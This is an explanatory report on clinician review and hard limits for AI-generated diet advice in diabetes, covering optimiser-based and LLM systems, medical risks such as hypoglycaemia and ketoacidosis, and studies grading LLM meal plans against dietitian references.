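# Clinician review and hard limits on AI-generated diet advice for people with diabetes

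## What does it mean for a clinician to review AI diet advice?

Some AI systems now write daily diet advice for people with diabetes. In clinician review, a nurse, dietitian or doctor checks that advice and can rate it, change it or stop it. In a trial in San Antonio, Texas, for example, ten people with type 2 diabetes received a text message every day for three months. Each message contained an example meal plan, a line of encouragement and a step goal. One sample plan included a cup of cottage cheese, three ounces of mozzarella, a cup of cooked mushrooms and a cup and a half of blueberries. The step goal was one the person had reached on about three of the last ten days.

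Faruqui, Alaeddini and colleagues describe how they produced these messages in *Nurse-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Precision Management of Type 2 Diabetes* (2024). A model computed the day's nutrients from each person's records of food, activity, weight and glucose, searching only within limits that the researchers had discussed with nurses and nutritionists. Staff picked the line of encouragement by hand from more than 200. Shiyu Li, a behavioural scientist on the team, describes the same division of labour in LSU's interview *AI Digital Twins Bring Personalized Diabetes Care Into Daily Life* (2026), where she says the dietitian defines the nutritional limits and the system personalises the advice within them.

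### Diabetes and its measurements

The body breaks most food down into glucose, a sugar, and releases it into the blood. As the CDC's *Diabetes Basics* explains, the pancreas then releases insulin, a hormone that lets glucose enter the cells. In diabetes, the body makes too little insulin or responds to it poorly, so glucose stays in the blood.

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and the person must take insulin every day to stay alive. In type 2, the more common form, the body still makes insulin but does not use it well. Emory University's *Type 1 diabetes (T1D)* reports that type 2 usually appears in middle age or later, though children can develop it too. Everyone with type 1 and some people with type 2 must match their mealtime insulin dose to the carbohydrate they eat, so a wrong carbohydrate figure in a meal plan can lead to a wrong dose. The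 Texas trial enrolled only people with type 2.

American clinics measure blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while British clinics, among others, use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Dividing a figure in mg/dL by 18 converts it to mmol/L. People who wear a continuous glucose monitor usually aim to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). The American Diabetes Association's *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2026), part of the yearly standards that guide diabetes care in the United States, includes this range. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is too low and is usually called hypoglycaemia.

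A single glucose reading shows the level at one moment. Doctors also use HbA1c, a blood test of how much glucose has stuck to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The result is a percentage that reflects average glucose over about three months. *The A1C Test & Diabetes*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's diabetes institute, lists a normal value as below 5.7%. One day's meals barely change HbA1c, so a system that sends new advice every morning has to work from daily glucose and weight. HbA1c can show only much later whether the advice helped.

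### Carbohydrate and the two diets

Carbohydrate affects glucose after a meal more than any other part of the diet. It comes as sugars, which the body breaks down quickly, starches, which take longer, and fibre, which the body mostly cannot digest. Net carbohydrate is total carbohydrate minus fibre, so a day's food with 45 g of carbohydrate, including 15 g of fibre, has 30 g of net carbohydrate.

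Net carbohydrate is an inexact measure because the body partly digests and absorbs some kinds of fibre, which can still raise glucose, as Lancaster General Health's *Total Carbohydrates vs. Net Carbs* points out. Definitions also differ, and the University of Georgia's also subtracts non-nutritive sweeteners. The US Food and Drug Administration has never defined the term, and the American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes & Food* advises people to look at total carbohydrate instead. Yet many ketogenic diets, including the one in the Texas trial, depend on net carbohydrate.

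A ketogenic diet cuts carbohydrate so far that the body burns fat for much of its energy and makes ketones, acids whose moderate rise in the blood is called nutritional ketosis. *Nutrition Therapy for Adults With Diabetes or Prediabetes* (Evert, Dennison and colleagues, 2019), a consensus report for the American Diabetes Association, gives the usual goal as 20 to 50 g of non-fibre carbohydrate a day, with more than half of all calories typically coming from fat. It also reports that people with diabetes get about 45% of their calories from carbohydrate on average. For someone eating 2,000 kcal a day that is about 225 g, so the diet removes most of it. The diet excludes bread, rice, pasta, potatoes and sweets, and consists mainly of meat, fish, eggs, cheese, nuts, oils, salad greens and other low-starch vegetables.

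Even the range of 20 to 50 g needs checking, because the association's 2026 standards describe a ketogenic diet as 20 to 50 g of *total* carbohydrate. The same standards recommend at least 14 g of fibre per 1,000 kcal, or 28 g on a 2,000 kcal diet. A person who eats that much fibre and limits total carbohydrate to 50 g eats 22 g of net carbohydrate. If the limit is 50 g net, the same person can eat 78 g in total. Anyone who writes the limit into software has to specify whether it applies to total or net carbohydrate.

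The low-fat diet, by contrast, gets at most 30% of its calories from fat and at most 10% from saturated fat, as Evert and colleagues define it. On 2,000 kcal a day, that allows about 67 g of fat. The person can still eat starches and fruit, along with vegetables, lean protein and low-fat dairy, but has to limit oils, butter, cheese and fatty meat.

Neither diet is right for everyone with diabetes. According to the 2026 standards, there is no ideal split of calories between carbohydrate, protein and fat, and a plan should start from what the person already eats, prefers and needs. The standards also rule out very-low-carbohydrate diets for some people, such as those taking diabetes drugs that raise the risk of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of ketones. A general rule therefore cannot determine what a model may recommend to a given patient, because someone has to know the patient's drugs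 and other illnesses. The guidance also changes, and AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reported in June that an updated consensus report was coming.

### Three kinds of system

The Texas system combined a predictive model with an optimiser. The model was a neural network, a program that finds patterns in past data, and it predicted the next day's glucose and weight from what a person ate and how much they moved. The optimiser started with a set of possible combinations of food and activity, scored each by its predicted result, shifted them all towards the best ones found so far, and repeated the process many times. A separate program turned the best nutrient totals into foods and serving sizes. In one published example, a participant had eaten 39 g of net carbohydrate and had a glucose of 134 mg/dL. The system suggested 30 g, among other changes, and predicted a glucose of 110 mg/dL.

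The researchers call the predictive part a digital twin, meaning a model fitted to patient data that predicts how glucose or weight will respond to food and activity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, use the term more narrowly, for a computational copy of one real person that is repeatedly updated with that person's data and used to simulate what might happen next. Li describes a personalised model for each patient, but in the 2024 paper the team retrained the model every week and tuned it to four groups of patients, divided by diet and by whether they had kidney disease. A reviewer should know that the model was tuned to groups, because its forecasts can miss what is unusual about an individual patient.

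Commercial products combine similar parts. Twin Health's Twin Precision Treatment pairs remote human coaching with a glucose monitor, an activity tracker, laboratory data and prediction algorithms, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes*.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind general chatbots, instead writes a week of meals as text when a user describes a patient and asks for a plan. It can handle requests no programmer foresaw, such as meals for a night-shift worker who dislikes fish. But it composes the plan word by word, and it does not calculate the total carbohydrate unless someone connects it to a calculator and a food database. Zhang and colleagues treat such plans as drafts for a professional to review, especially when the patient has several diseases, a food allergy, a nutrient to limit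 for medical reasons or a culturally specific diet.

Hybrid systems are meant to combine an LLM's fluency with accurate arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which Papastratis and colleagues combined ChatGPT with a deep generative model trained to produce meal plans, then checked the plans against European and World Health Organization nutrient requirements. Another approach connects an LLM to a knowledge graph, a structured store of foods, nutrients and medical rules, so that a request for a low-sodium dinner without nuts becomes a search limited to meals that meet both conditions. Zhang and colleagues consider this approach a proposal that still needs clinical testing.

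For the reviewer, these systems differ in practice in where a limit can be set. An optimiser's code can include the limit, so that the search stays within the permitted range. With an LLM, the limit is usually written in the instructions, which the model may not follow, so a person or a second program has to count the grams afterwards. A hybrid can enforce the limit in its numerical part, provided the LLM does not change the portions when it writes the message.

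### Hard limits and soft penalties

A hard limit is a value that a recommendation must not cross, even if crossing it would improve the recommendation in other ways. A soft penalty makes the model's objective score worse when a value is undesirable, but improvements elsewhere can outweigh it.

Suppose an optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Net carbohydrate has a hard limit of 50 g. Predicted glucose between 131 and 140 mg/dL adds a soft penalty of 10, an example figure from Faruqui and colleagues. The other numbers here are illustrative. A higher body-weight penalty means less progress towards the person's target weight.

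| Plan | Net carbohydrate | Predicted glucose | Weight cost | Glucose penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 g | 128 mg/dL | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 40 g | 135 mg/dL | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 60 g | 125 mg/dL | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Plan C has by far the lowest score, where lower is better, but the hard limit excludes it. Of the other two, B scores better even though its predicted glucose is too high, because its advantage on weight is larger than the glucose penalty. If a nurse raises the penalty to 20, B's score becomes 22 and A ranks first.

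A very large penalty, say 1,000, will look like a hard limit as long as some acceptable plan exists. If none exists, an optimiser with only a penalty still returns the bad plan that scores best, and the patient may receive it. An optimiser with a hard limit returns no plan, and a person has to step in.

Anyone with a food table can check whether a meal plan stays within a carbohydrate limit, but a limit on predicted glucose constrains only the prediction. If the model predicts 120 mg/dL and the patient's glucose falls to 60, the patient has hypoglycaemia even though the plan stayed within its limit.

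### What the clinician does

Clinicians can oversee an AI diet system in three ways. They can set the limits before the model computes anything. They can rate its suggestions so that the developers or the software can correct later ones. Or they can read each message before it goes out and release, change or stop it.

Only the last of these has a person review a particular piece of advice before it reaches the patient. Limits catch the dangers that someone anticipated. A rating given after a message is sent can improve later advice, but it can't change that message. Descriptions of these systems often use "human in the loop" for all of this, and Li applies the phrase to her whole team, so a patient can't tell from the phrase alone whether anyone read the message.

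Li's team included engineers, nursing scientists, a physician and a dietitian. In ordinary American care, the roles are more sharply divided. Nurses, pharmacists and others can teach general healthy eating, but only a registered dietitian can deliver and bill for individual diet treatment, known as medical nutrition therapy. Doctors and other prescribers matter most when a diet changes how much medicine a person needs. The 2026 standards call for consistent medical oversight of anyone on a very-low-carbohydrate diet, since insulin and other diabetes drugs may need adjusting to prevent hypoglycaemia.

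Health systems want AI for diet advice mainly because people decide what to eat several times a day but see a professional only a few times a year. Li writes that patients usually see a doctor every three to six months. Evert and colleagues cite a recommendation that patients see a dietitian three to six times in the six months after diagnosis and at least once a year after that. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for three hours of medical nutrition therapy in the first year and up to two hours in each later year, with more if the treatment changes.

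Many people get less than that. In the United States, fewer than 10% of people with a referral for diabetes education through Medicare or their health insurance receive it, according to the American Diabetes Association. *Individual Dietary Consultation Utilization and Patient-Reported Experiences*, a 2026 study from Israel, cites research from several countries in which fewer than half of people with type 2 diabetes attended diet education or consultations.

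A shortage of staff is one explanation. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Digital Twin to Extend Virtual Precision Diabetes Care Between Visits*, a 2026 preprint on the Texas trial, says that limited staff and visit capacity restrict coaching between appointments. The American Diabetes Association also lists missing referrals, cost, transport, inconvenient timing and patients who see no benefit in going. A daily text could help with transport and timing, but it would do less for a patient who never gets a referral if the AI programme also requires one.

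Review also uses the same scarce hours. If a dietitian spent all of Medicare's two-hour yearly allowance reading one patient's daily messages, they would have about 20 seconds for each.

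## How can diet advice harm a person with diabetes?

The most urgent dangers arise when a person's diet doesn't suit their medicine. A plan with 30 g of net carbohydrate a day may suit someone who takes only metformin. The same plan could cause hypoglycaemia in someone who injects insulin, and ketoacidosis in someone who takes an SGLT2 inhibitor. Other harms build up over weeks or months, for example when a person with kidney disease gets too much potassium or a dieter gets too little protein.

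### Hypoglycaemia when the dose stays the same

If a new diet plan cuts the carbohydrate in a meal but the person still injects their old insulin dose, the extra insulin keeps removing glucose from the blood.

As an illustration, suppose a person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 30 mg/dL. They usually eat 60 g of carbohydrate at dinner and take 6 units. A new diet plan cuts dinner to 20 g, which needs only 2 units. If they still take 6, the 4 extra units could lower their glucose by 120 mg/dL, from 150 to 30. The liver would release some glucose and slow the fall, but at 30 mg/dL a person can lose consciousness.

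Sulfonylureas, tablets such as glipizide and glimepiride, cause a similar problem because they make the pancreas release insulin even when food supplies little glucose. Meglitinides do the same but act for a shorter time. Clinically significant hypoglycaemia is rare in people who take only other kinds of diabetes drug, so a reviewer needs the drug list before judging advice to cut carbohydrates.

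Doctors grade hypoglycaemia in three levels. Level 1 runs from 54 to just under 70 mg/dL (3.0 to 3.9 mmol/L) and often brings shaking, sweating and hunger. Level 2 is below 54 mg/dL, where the brain begins to run short of glucose and the person needs treatment at once. Level 3 is any episode in which the person needs someone else's help, whatever the reading. Some people no longer feel the early symptoms, especially after many years of diabetes or repeated episodes, and confusion may be their first sign. A system that relies on patients to report symptoms will miss these episodes.

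Hospitals disagree about how low a glucose reading should be to trigger a call to a doctor. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, a 2026 study, reports the limits for adults at 73 hospitals. About 70% set the limit below 54 mg/dL, and only one set it at 70 mg/dL. A developer who copied a local hospital's limit could therefore build an alarm that goes off only after the patient is in serious trouble.

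Treating hypoglycaemia can also conflict with a low-carbohydrate diet. The usual remedy is 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate, preferably pure glucose, with another test after 15 minutes and a second dose if blood glucose is still low. Two doses use up the whole allowance on a plan limited to 30 g of carbohydrate a day. Cheese and nuts, which a person on a ketogenic diet is likely to have at hand, are poor substitutes because fat slows the rise in glucose and protein can prompt the body to release more insulin. Patients on a plan with a carbohydrate limit need to be told that the limit does not apply to treating hypoglycaemia.

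The American Diabetes Association recommends that people who take the same insulin dose every day eat consistent amounts of carbohydrate at consistent times. A system that changes their carbohydrate target each morning contradicts this advice. Meals high in fat or protein are also harder to match with insulin because they can raise glucose hours later. The association suggests checking glucose three hours after eating and being cautious about raising the insulin dose.

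The risk also changes with circumstances that a food diary won't show. Older people and people with kidney disease have more hypoglycaemia. Several common antibiotics, including the fluoroquinolones, can sharply strengthen the effect of a sulfonylurea, so a plan that was safe last week may not be safe while the person is taking one of them for a chest infection. Food insecurity, meaning limited or uncertain access to enough food, affects 16% of American adults with diabetes, compared with 9% of other adults. Someone who can't afford the salmon and berries in their plan may skip meals while taking their usual dose.

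### Ketosis and ketoacidosis

Insulin also limits how fast the body breaks down fat. On a ketogenic diet, insulin falls, fat cells release more fatty acids, and the liver turns some of them into ketones. Enough insulin usually remains to limit this process, and blood ketones typically stay between about 0.5 and 3 mmol/L, the range usually given for nutritional ketosis.

If the body has far too little insulin, the liver makes ketones faster than the body can use or excrete them. Ketones are acids, so the blood becomes acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis. It can develop within hours, and the person may pass a lot of urine, vomit and become dehydrated. In recent American data on people admitted to hospital with ketoacidosis, about 0.2% of those with type 1 diabetes and 1% of those with type 2 died there.

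The current diagnostic criteria come from *Hyperglycemic Crises in Adults With Diabetes* (Fadini, 2024), a consensus report by the American Diabetes Association and several other specialist societies. A diagnosis requires all three of the following:

- glucose of at least 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L), or a history of diabetes at any glucose level;
- blood ketones of at least 3.0 mmol/L, or a urine ketone strip of 2+ or higher;
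- acidic blood, shown by a pH below 7.3, bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L, or both.

A ketone reading of 3.0 mmol/L is at the top of the range for nutritional ketosis and the bottom of the range for ketoacidosis. A home meter can't distinguish the two at that level, because only a laboratory test shows whether the blood is acidic. Nausea and tiredness don't distinguish them either, because both are common in the first days of a ketogenic diet and are also early signs of ketoacidosis. A coaching message that tells a nauseated patient to continue the diet could therefore delay treatment.

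The glucose criterion for diagnosing ketoacidosis has changed the most. The 2009 criteria required glucose above 250 mg/dL, but a history of diabetes is now enough to meet the criterion, according to the European Association for the Study of Diabetes (EASD). Roughly one in ten people with ketoacidosis have glucose below 200 mg/dL when they reach care. A system that monitors only glucose could rate such a person's day as good.

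### SGLT2 inhibitors

In patients taking SGLT2 inhibitors, such as canagliflozin, dapagliflozin and empagliflozin, blood glucose is more likely to be near normal during ketoacidosis. These drugs lower blood glucose by making the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. In response, the pancreas releases less insulin, or the patient injects less, so the liver makes more ketones. Because the kidneys keep removing glucose, blood glucose stays near normal while ketones rise. A very-low-carbohydrate diet reduces insulin further, which raises ketones more.

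The FDA, the US drug regulator, warned of ketoacidosis with these drugs in May 2015 and later added the warning to their labels. It tells doctors who suspect ketoacidosis to stop the drug and start treatment promptly. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, noted that some patients in an early set of 20 cases had glucose below 200 mg/dL. Only half of the cases had a recognisable trigger, such as infection, eating less or taking less insulin.

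A later review listed more possible triggers, including a low-carbohydrate diet and a cut in total calories. Patient Care Online's *FDA Adds New Warnings on SGLT2 Inhibitors* reports a median of 43 days from starting the drug to ketoacidosis, with a range of one day to a year. Checking the drug list only on the day a patient joins a diet programme is therefore not enough. A cardiologist may prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure months later, and the patient may not think of it as a diabetes drug.

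Ketoacidosis remains uncommon for most people with type 2 diabetes who take these drugs, at 0.6 to 4.9 cases per 1,000 patients a year. Taken together, four randomised trials suggest that the drugs make it about 2.5 times as likely (margin of error 1.2 to 5.2). In type 1 diabetes, for which the FDA has not approved the drugs, users have 5 to 17 times the risk of non-users.

None of these figures gives the risk of combining an SGLT2 inhibitor with a ketogenic diet. The evidence is mainly case reports, which show that harm can occur but not how often. Studies of people taking the drugs while fasting from dawn to dusk during Ramadan found no significant change in ketosis, though a daily fast that ends at sunset differs from weeks of carbohydrate restriction.

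The American Diabetes Association is cautious about very-low-carbohydrate diets for people taking SGLT2 inhibitors, but its 2026 standards word the advice in two ways. In the main text, it advises anyone taking one of these drugs to avoid the diet. Its formal recommendation, which rests on expert opinion, covers people on the drug who are also at risk of ketoacidosis. Anyone writing a software rule has to choose between the two. The broader version is safer and easier to apply, since the software only needs to check which drugs a person takes, but it excludes some people who might have managed the diet without trouble.

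The FDA issued its warning in 2015, years before chatbots began writing meal plans. The cases behind it show that the drug and a change in eating can together injure a person, whoever gives the diet advice. These cases can't be used to estimate how often AI advice leads to such an injury.

### Changing the drugs with the diet

Supervised low-carbohydrate programmes avoid much of this risk by changing the patient's drugs as the diet starts. A prescriber has to do this before the first low-carbohydrate day, because glucose can drop with the first meal. The 2026 standards' advice on very-low-carbohydrate diets does not give a percentage by which to cut each dose, so the prescriber has to judge from the patient's glucose, current dose and history of hypoglycaemia, then check the readings and adjust again.

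Each kind of drug needs its own decision:

- **Mealtime insulin** falls roughly in line with carbohydrate, from 6 units to 2 in the dinner example.
- **Long-acting insulin** may also need to come down, but a person with type 1 diabetes must not stop it, even when they are not eating.
- **Sulfonylureas** often need a lower dose, or the prescriber stops them.
- **SGLT2 inhibitors** and very-low-carbohydrate diets don't mix, so the patient has to give up one of them. Stopping the drug has a cost, because many people take it to protect the heart or kidneys.
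- **Metformin** rarely causes hypoglycaemia by itself, so most people can continue it.
- **Blood pressure drugs** may become too strong, because people lose water and salt in the first weeks of the diet.

The remedies can also conflict. Cutting insulin or stopping a sulfonylurea protects against hypoglycaemia, but Patient Care Online reports both as possible triggers for ketoacidosis in people taking SGLT2 inhibitors. If a prescriber cuts the insulin and overlooks the SGLT2 inhibitor, the patient may avoid hypoglycaemia but develop ketoacidosis.

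Doses may also have to go back up. Many people find a low-carbohydrate diet hard to sustain, and if someone returns to eating rice and bread while still on a reduced dose of insulin, their glucose will rise. A daily advice system may detect the change in diet from food records before the doctor does, but the patient benefits only if the system alerts someone who can prescribe.

### Kidney disease

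Healthy kidneys remove surplus potassium and the waste from protein. Damaged kidneys do this less well, so the safe range for both nutrients depends on how well the kidneys work.

Doctors used to prescribe low-protein diets for people with diabetic kidney disease. The current standards advise against going below 0.8 g of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, because a lower intake does not slow the loss of kidney function and may cause malnutrition. The usual range for the general public is 0.8 to 1.5 g per kilogram, or 64 to 120 g a day for someone who weighs 80 kg. People on dialysis usually need more than 0.8 g per kilogram, because the treatment removes some protein.

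The protein range can also be stated as 15 to 20% of calories, but when a person diets, this can give less protein than the range based on body weight. On 1,200 kcal a day, 15% is 45 g of protein and 20% is 60 g, both below the 64 g minimum for a person who weighs 80 kg. A protein limit written as a percentage would therefore let the amount fall when a dieter needs protein to preserve muscle.

Protein targets based on body weight also need to specify whether they use actual or ideal weight. One ketogenic diet in the standards set protein at about 1.5 g per kilogram of ideal weight. For someone who weighs 110 kg and has an ideal weight of 70 kg, that is 105 g a day, but a program that used actual weight would calculate 165 g. In any case, the standards do not recommend very-low-carbohydrate diets for people with kidney disease.

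Too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm and, at high levels, stop the heart. Laboratories commonly flag a result above 5.0 to 5.5 mmol/L. The safe daily amount of potassium in food depends on kidney function, blood tests and drugs, including some common blood pressure drugs that raise potassium, so no single limit suits everyone. Spinach, avocado, mushrooms and nuts fit a ketogenic diet but are high in potassium, as are the beans and potatoes in many low-fat plans. Some salt substitutes are largely potassium chloride, so advice to use them to lower sodium could harm a person with kidney disease.

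### Too little food

Weight loss is often a goal of treatment. According to the standards, people with diabetes and excess weight should lose at least 5% of their body weight, and a loss of 15% may be appropriate for some. The speed of the loss also matters. Someone who eats far too little loses muscle along with fat and may run short of vitamins and minerals, and fast weight loss raises the risk of gallstones. Doctors usually reserve diets below 800 kcal a day for patients who have medical supervision.

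Eating too little can also bring on the emergencies described above. A person on insulin may become hypoglycaemic, and a person on an SGLT2 inhibitor may develop ketoacidosis. An optimiser scored on lowering weight and glucose could favour very small meals, because both fall when a person hardly eats. It therefore needs a minimum for energy intake as well as a maximum.

Newer drugs such as semaglutide, a GLP-1 receptor agonist, make a plan harder to check because they reduce appetite. A plan may contain 1,500 kcal and enough protein, but the patient may feel full after eating half of it. The reviewer then has to look at what the patient ate. For anyone trying to lose weight, the standards recommend monitoring for too little protein and for missing vitamins and minerals. They also recommend regular strength training to preserve muscle.

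### Pregnancy and eating disorders

The standards do not recommend very-low-carbohydrate diets for children or for people who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Ketoacidosis complicates up to 2% of pregnancies in women who already had diabetes, and it can seriously harm the mother and fetus. It may occur at a glucose below 200 mg/dL, and severe vomiting in pregnancy makes it harder to recognise. Because a patient can become pregnant during a diet programme, patients need to be asked about pregnancy more than once.

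People who have an eating disorder, or are at risk of one, should also avoid these diets. The format of the advice can harm them even if every meal is well balanced. The American Diabetes Association warns that rigid meal plans and strict tracking of food or weight can be unsuitable for people at higher risk, and AI diet systems often depend on such tracking. Some people also cut their medication to reduce hunger, or eat far more than they need when treating hypoglycaemia. The association recommends asking about past dieting and disordered eating, which a glucose trace cannot show.

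### The case for low-carbohydrate diets

Low-carbohydrate diets remain in use because they can lower glucose, sometimes enough for a person to need less medicine. In its 2026 standards, the American Diabetes Association advises clinicians to consider reducing carbohydrate for some adults with diabetes. When it announced the standards, it also listed low-carbohydrate diets among the eating patterns with evidence for preventing type 2 diabetes.

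Trials have found that carbohydrate restriction lowers HbA1c in the first six months, especially when carbohydrate supplies less than 26% of calories, but the advantage over other diets shrinks after a year. An analysis of six trials with 524 participants, each lasting at least 12 months, found better blood fats but no clear improvement in glucose control. Many participants also lost weight, which lowers glucose by itself, so it is hard to say how much of the early benefit came from eating less carbohydrate.

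The strictest low-carbohydrate diets have weaker support. In a 12-week trial, a ketogenic diet did not lower HbA1c significantly more than a low-carbohydrate Mediterranean diet, and it raised LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart disease. For a patient who takes insulin or an SGLT2 inhibitor, cutting carbohydrates moderately may therefore offer similar benefit with less danger.

"Low carbohydrate" has no fixed meaning. Evert and colleagues use the term for diets with 26 to 45% of calories from carbohydrate and call anything lower "very low". On 2,000 kcal a day, 26% is 130 g of carbohydrate, far above the 20 to 50 g of a ketogenic diet. The average person with diabetes already eats at the upper end of the "low" range. Depending on the definition, a warning about very-low-carbohydrate diets could apply to a plan with 120 g a day or only to one with 30 g.

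### Thresholds and the patients they affect

The thresholds below are for adults.

| Quantity | Danger | Clinical threshold | Patients for whom it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | Hypoglycaemia | Below 70 mg/dL: treat. Below 54 mg/dL: treat at once. Any level if the person needs help | Higher risk with insulin, sulfonylureas or meglitinides, in older people, and in those who no longer feel symptoms |
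| Blood ketones | Ketoacidosis | About 0.5 to 3 mmol/L in nutritional ketosis; 3.0 or more, with acidic blood, in ketoacidosis | Higher risk in type 1 diabetes, with SGLT2 inhibitors and in pregnancy, sometimes at near-normal glucose |
| Carbohydrate | Hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis | Low: 26 to 45% of calories. Very low: under 26%. Ketogenic: usually 20 to 50 g a day | Very low intake is unsuitable with SGLT2 inhibitors, kidney disease, pregnancy, breastfeeding or eating disorders; people on insulin or sulfonylureas may need lower doses |
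| Protein | Malnutrition and muscle loss | Usually 0.8 to 1.5 g per kg of body weight a day | Not below 0.8 g per kg in kidney disease; usually more on dialysis |
| Blood potassium | Disturbed heart rhythm | Above about 5.0 to 5.5 mmol/L | Higher risk in kidney disease and with some blood pressure drugs |
| Energy | Malnutrition, muscle loss and gallstones | Under 800 kcal a day only with medical supervision | More dangerous with insulin, sulfonylureas or SGLT2 inhibitors, in pregnancy and with eating disorders |

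## How accurate and safe are diet plans from current AI models?

Large language models can explain a diabetes diet well, but the menus they write often don't meet the numerical targets in the request. The stronger models seldom give advice that reviewers consider dangerous, and when they do, the patient usually has kidney disease. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests on fictional patients.

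### Menus that miss the calorie target

Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, used the same prompt to ask six model versions for a three-day, 1,800 kcal diet for people with type 2 diabetes, based on national and international guidelines. The researchers entered every food into nutrition software and compared the 18 daily menus with a diet that one dietitian wrote to the same specification. The developers of all six versions have since released newer models.

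| Daily average | Energy (kcal) | Carbohydrate (g) | Protein (g) | Fibre (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian's diet | 1,809 | 217 | 81 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,973 | 195 | 112 | 47 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 1,617 | 143 | 103 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 1,572 | 131 | 92 | 28 |
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 1,567 | 137 | 80 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,466 | 116 | 78 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,413 | 119 | 99 | 32 |

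On average, the AI menus had 208 fewer kcal and 77 g less carbohydrate than the dietitian's diet. Five of the six versions averaged more than 10% below 1,800 kcal, a margin that Karakas and colleagues consider clinically relevant.

A single menu can be off by much more than the average shortfall of 208 kcal. The researchers calculated limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between the AI menus and the reference. These limits lie 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average difference. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences scatter, was about 225 kcal, so the limits run from 649 kcal less than the dietitian's diet to 234 kcal more. Someone who asked for an 1,800 kcal day could therefore get between about 1,160 and 2,040 kcal.

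These limits pool six different versions, so they describe a version picked at random. ChatGPT-5 Auto's three menus were all close to their average of 1,567 kcal, and a consistent error is easier to correct than one that varies.

The carbohydrate gap is less clearly an error. The prompt contained no carbohydrate figure, and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards name no ideal share. The dietitian chose 48% of calories and the AI menus averaged about 35%, but another dietitian might have chosen less than 48%. Still, 35% counts as a low-carbohydrate diet under Evert and colleagues' definition, and a person on insulin who didn't realise the menu was low in carbohydrate could take too much insulin. The Gemini menus also averaged under 120 g of carbohydrate a day, below the Turkish diabetes guideline's minimum of 130 g.

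Five of the six versions exceeded 25 g of fibre a day, the guideline minimum for 1,800 kcal. Karakas and colleagues describe the fibre in most of the plans as insufficient, but four of those five fell short only of the dietitian's unusually fibre-rich diet. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded that too.

Two dietitians also scored the plans out of 10. ChatGPT-5 Instant scored 10 and 9 for clear and correct written advice, but only 5 and 4 for how well its stated nutrient figures matched its menu. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9 and 10 on that second measure, and no other version scored above 5. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the totals printed beside a menu. None of the models asked for more information about the patient.

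With a single prompt and a single reference diet, these results may not hold for other calorie targets or for patients with other illnesses.

### Patients whose guidelines conflict

In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder cases. They created 76 fictional patients, each with one to three of six conditions: type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. For 44 of these patients, the guidelines for their conditions conflicted. Nine models received every case in Turkish and in English, which produced 1,368 answers in October 2026. Each answer had to include daily nutrient targets, a one-day menu, foods to avoid, and interactions between food and drugs.

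A dietitian reviewed the 53 rules behind the patients' targets and corrected four of them. She also reviewed the checklist templates, and the researchers dropped three that she did not approve. The final checklists had 816 items. Some required a particular target or warning, some ruled out a danger such as bread for a patient with coeliac disease, and 60 stated how to resolve a conflict. Safety items and central targets counted double. Three or four LLMs then graded each answer, and none graded an answer from its own developer's models.

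One fictional patient is a 46-year-old woman who weighs 91.5 kg and has obesity and kidney disease. For obesity, the study recommends 1.0 to 1.5 g of protein per kilogram a day to preserve muscle during weight loss. Using her adjusted weight of 66.7 kg, that is 67 to 100 g. For kidney disease, it allows 0.55 to 0.8 g per kilogram, or 37 to 53 g, so no amount satisfies both rules. The researchers give priority to the kidney limit, with gradual weight loss and monitoring for malnutrition.

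Her conditions also require different calorie targets. The study's formula for obesity alone gives her roughly 1,310 to 1,560 kcal a day, but its minimum for kidney disease raises the range to between 1,668 and 1,868 kcal. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, correctly recommended about 50 g of protein, but it also recommended about 1,500 kcal, which would suit a woman of her size with healthy kidneys. Two of the three judges considered that calorie target a safety-critical error for her.

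Dietitians could also dispute the study's answer key. Its rule for kidney disease caps protein at 0.8 g per kilogram of body weight, but the American Diabetes Association treats that amount as the minimum for people with diabetic kidney disease.

The table gives the English result first and the Turkish result second. A clinical hazard is dangerous advice, such as potassium advice that doesn't account for a blood pressure drug. The term excludes wrong energy and protein targets.

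| Model | Weighted checklist covered | Conflicts fully resolved | Answers with a clinical hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% / 92% | 89% / 86% | 0% / 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% / 90% | 80% / 83% | 1% / 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% / 87% | 75% / 66% | 3% / 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% / 85% | 64% / 57% | 12% / 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% / 83% | 67% / 64% | 12% / 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% / 86% | 64% / 73% | 14% / 20% |
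| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% / 44% | 5% / 0% | 30% / 53% |
| Cosmos-8B | 39% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 59% / 72% |
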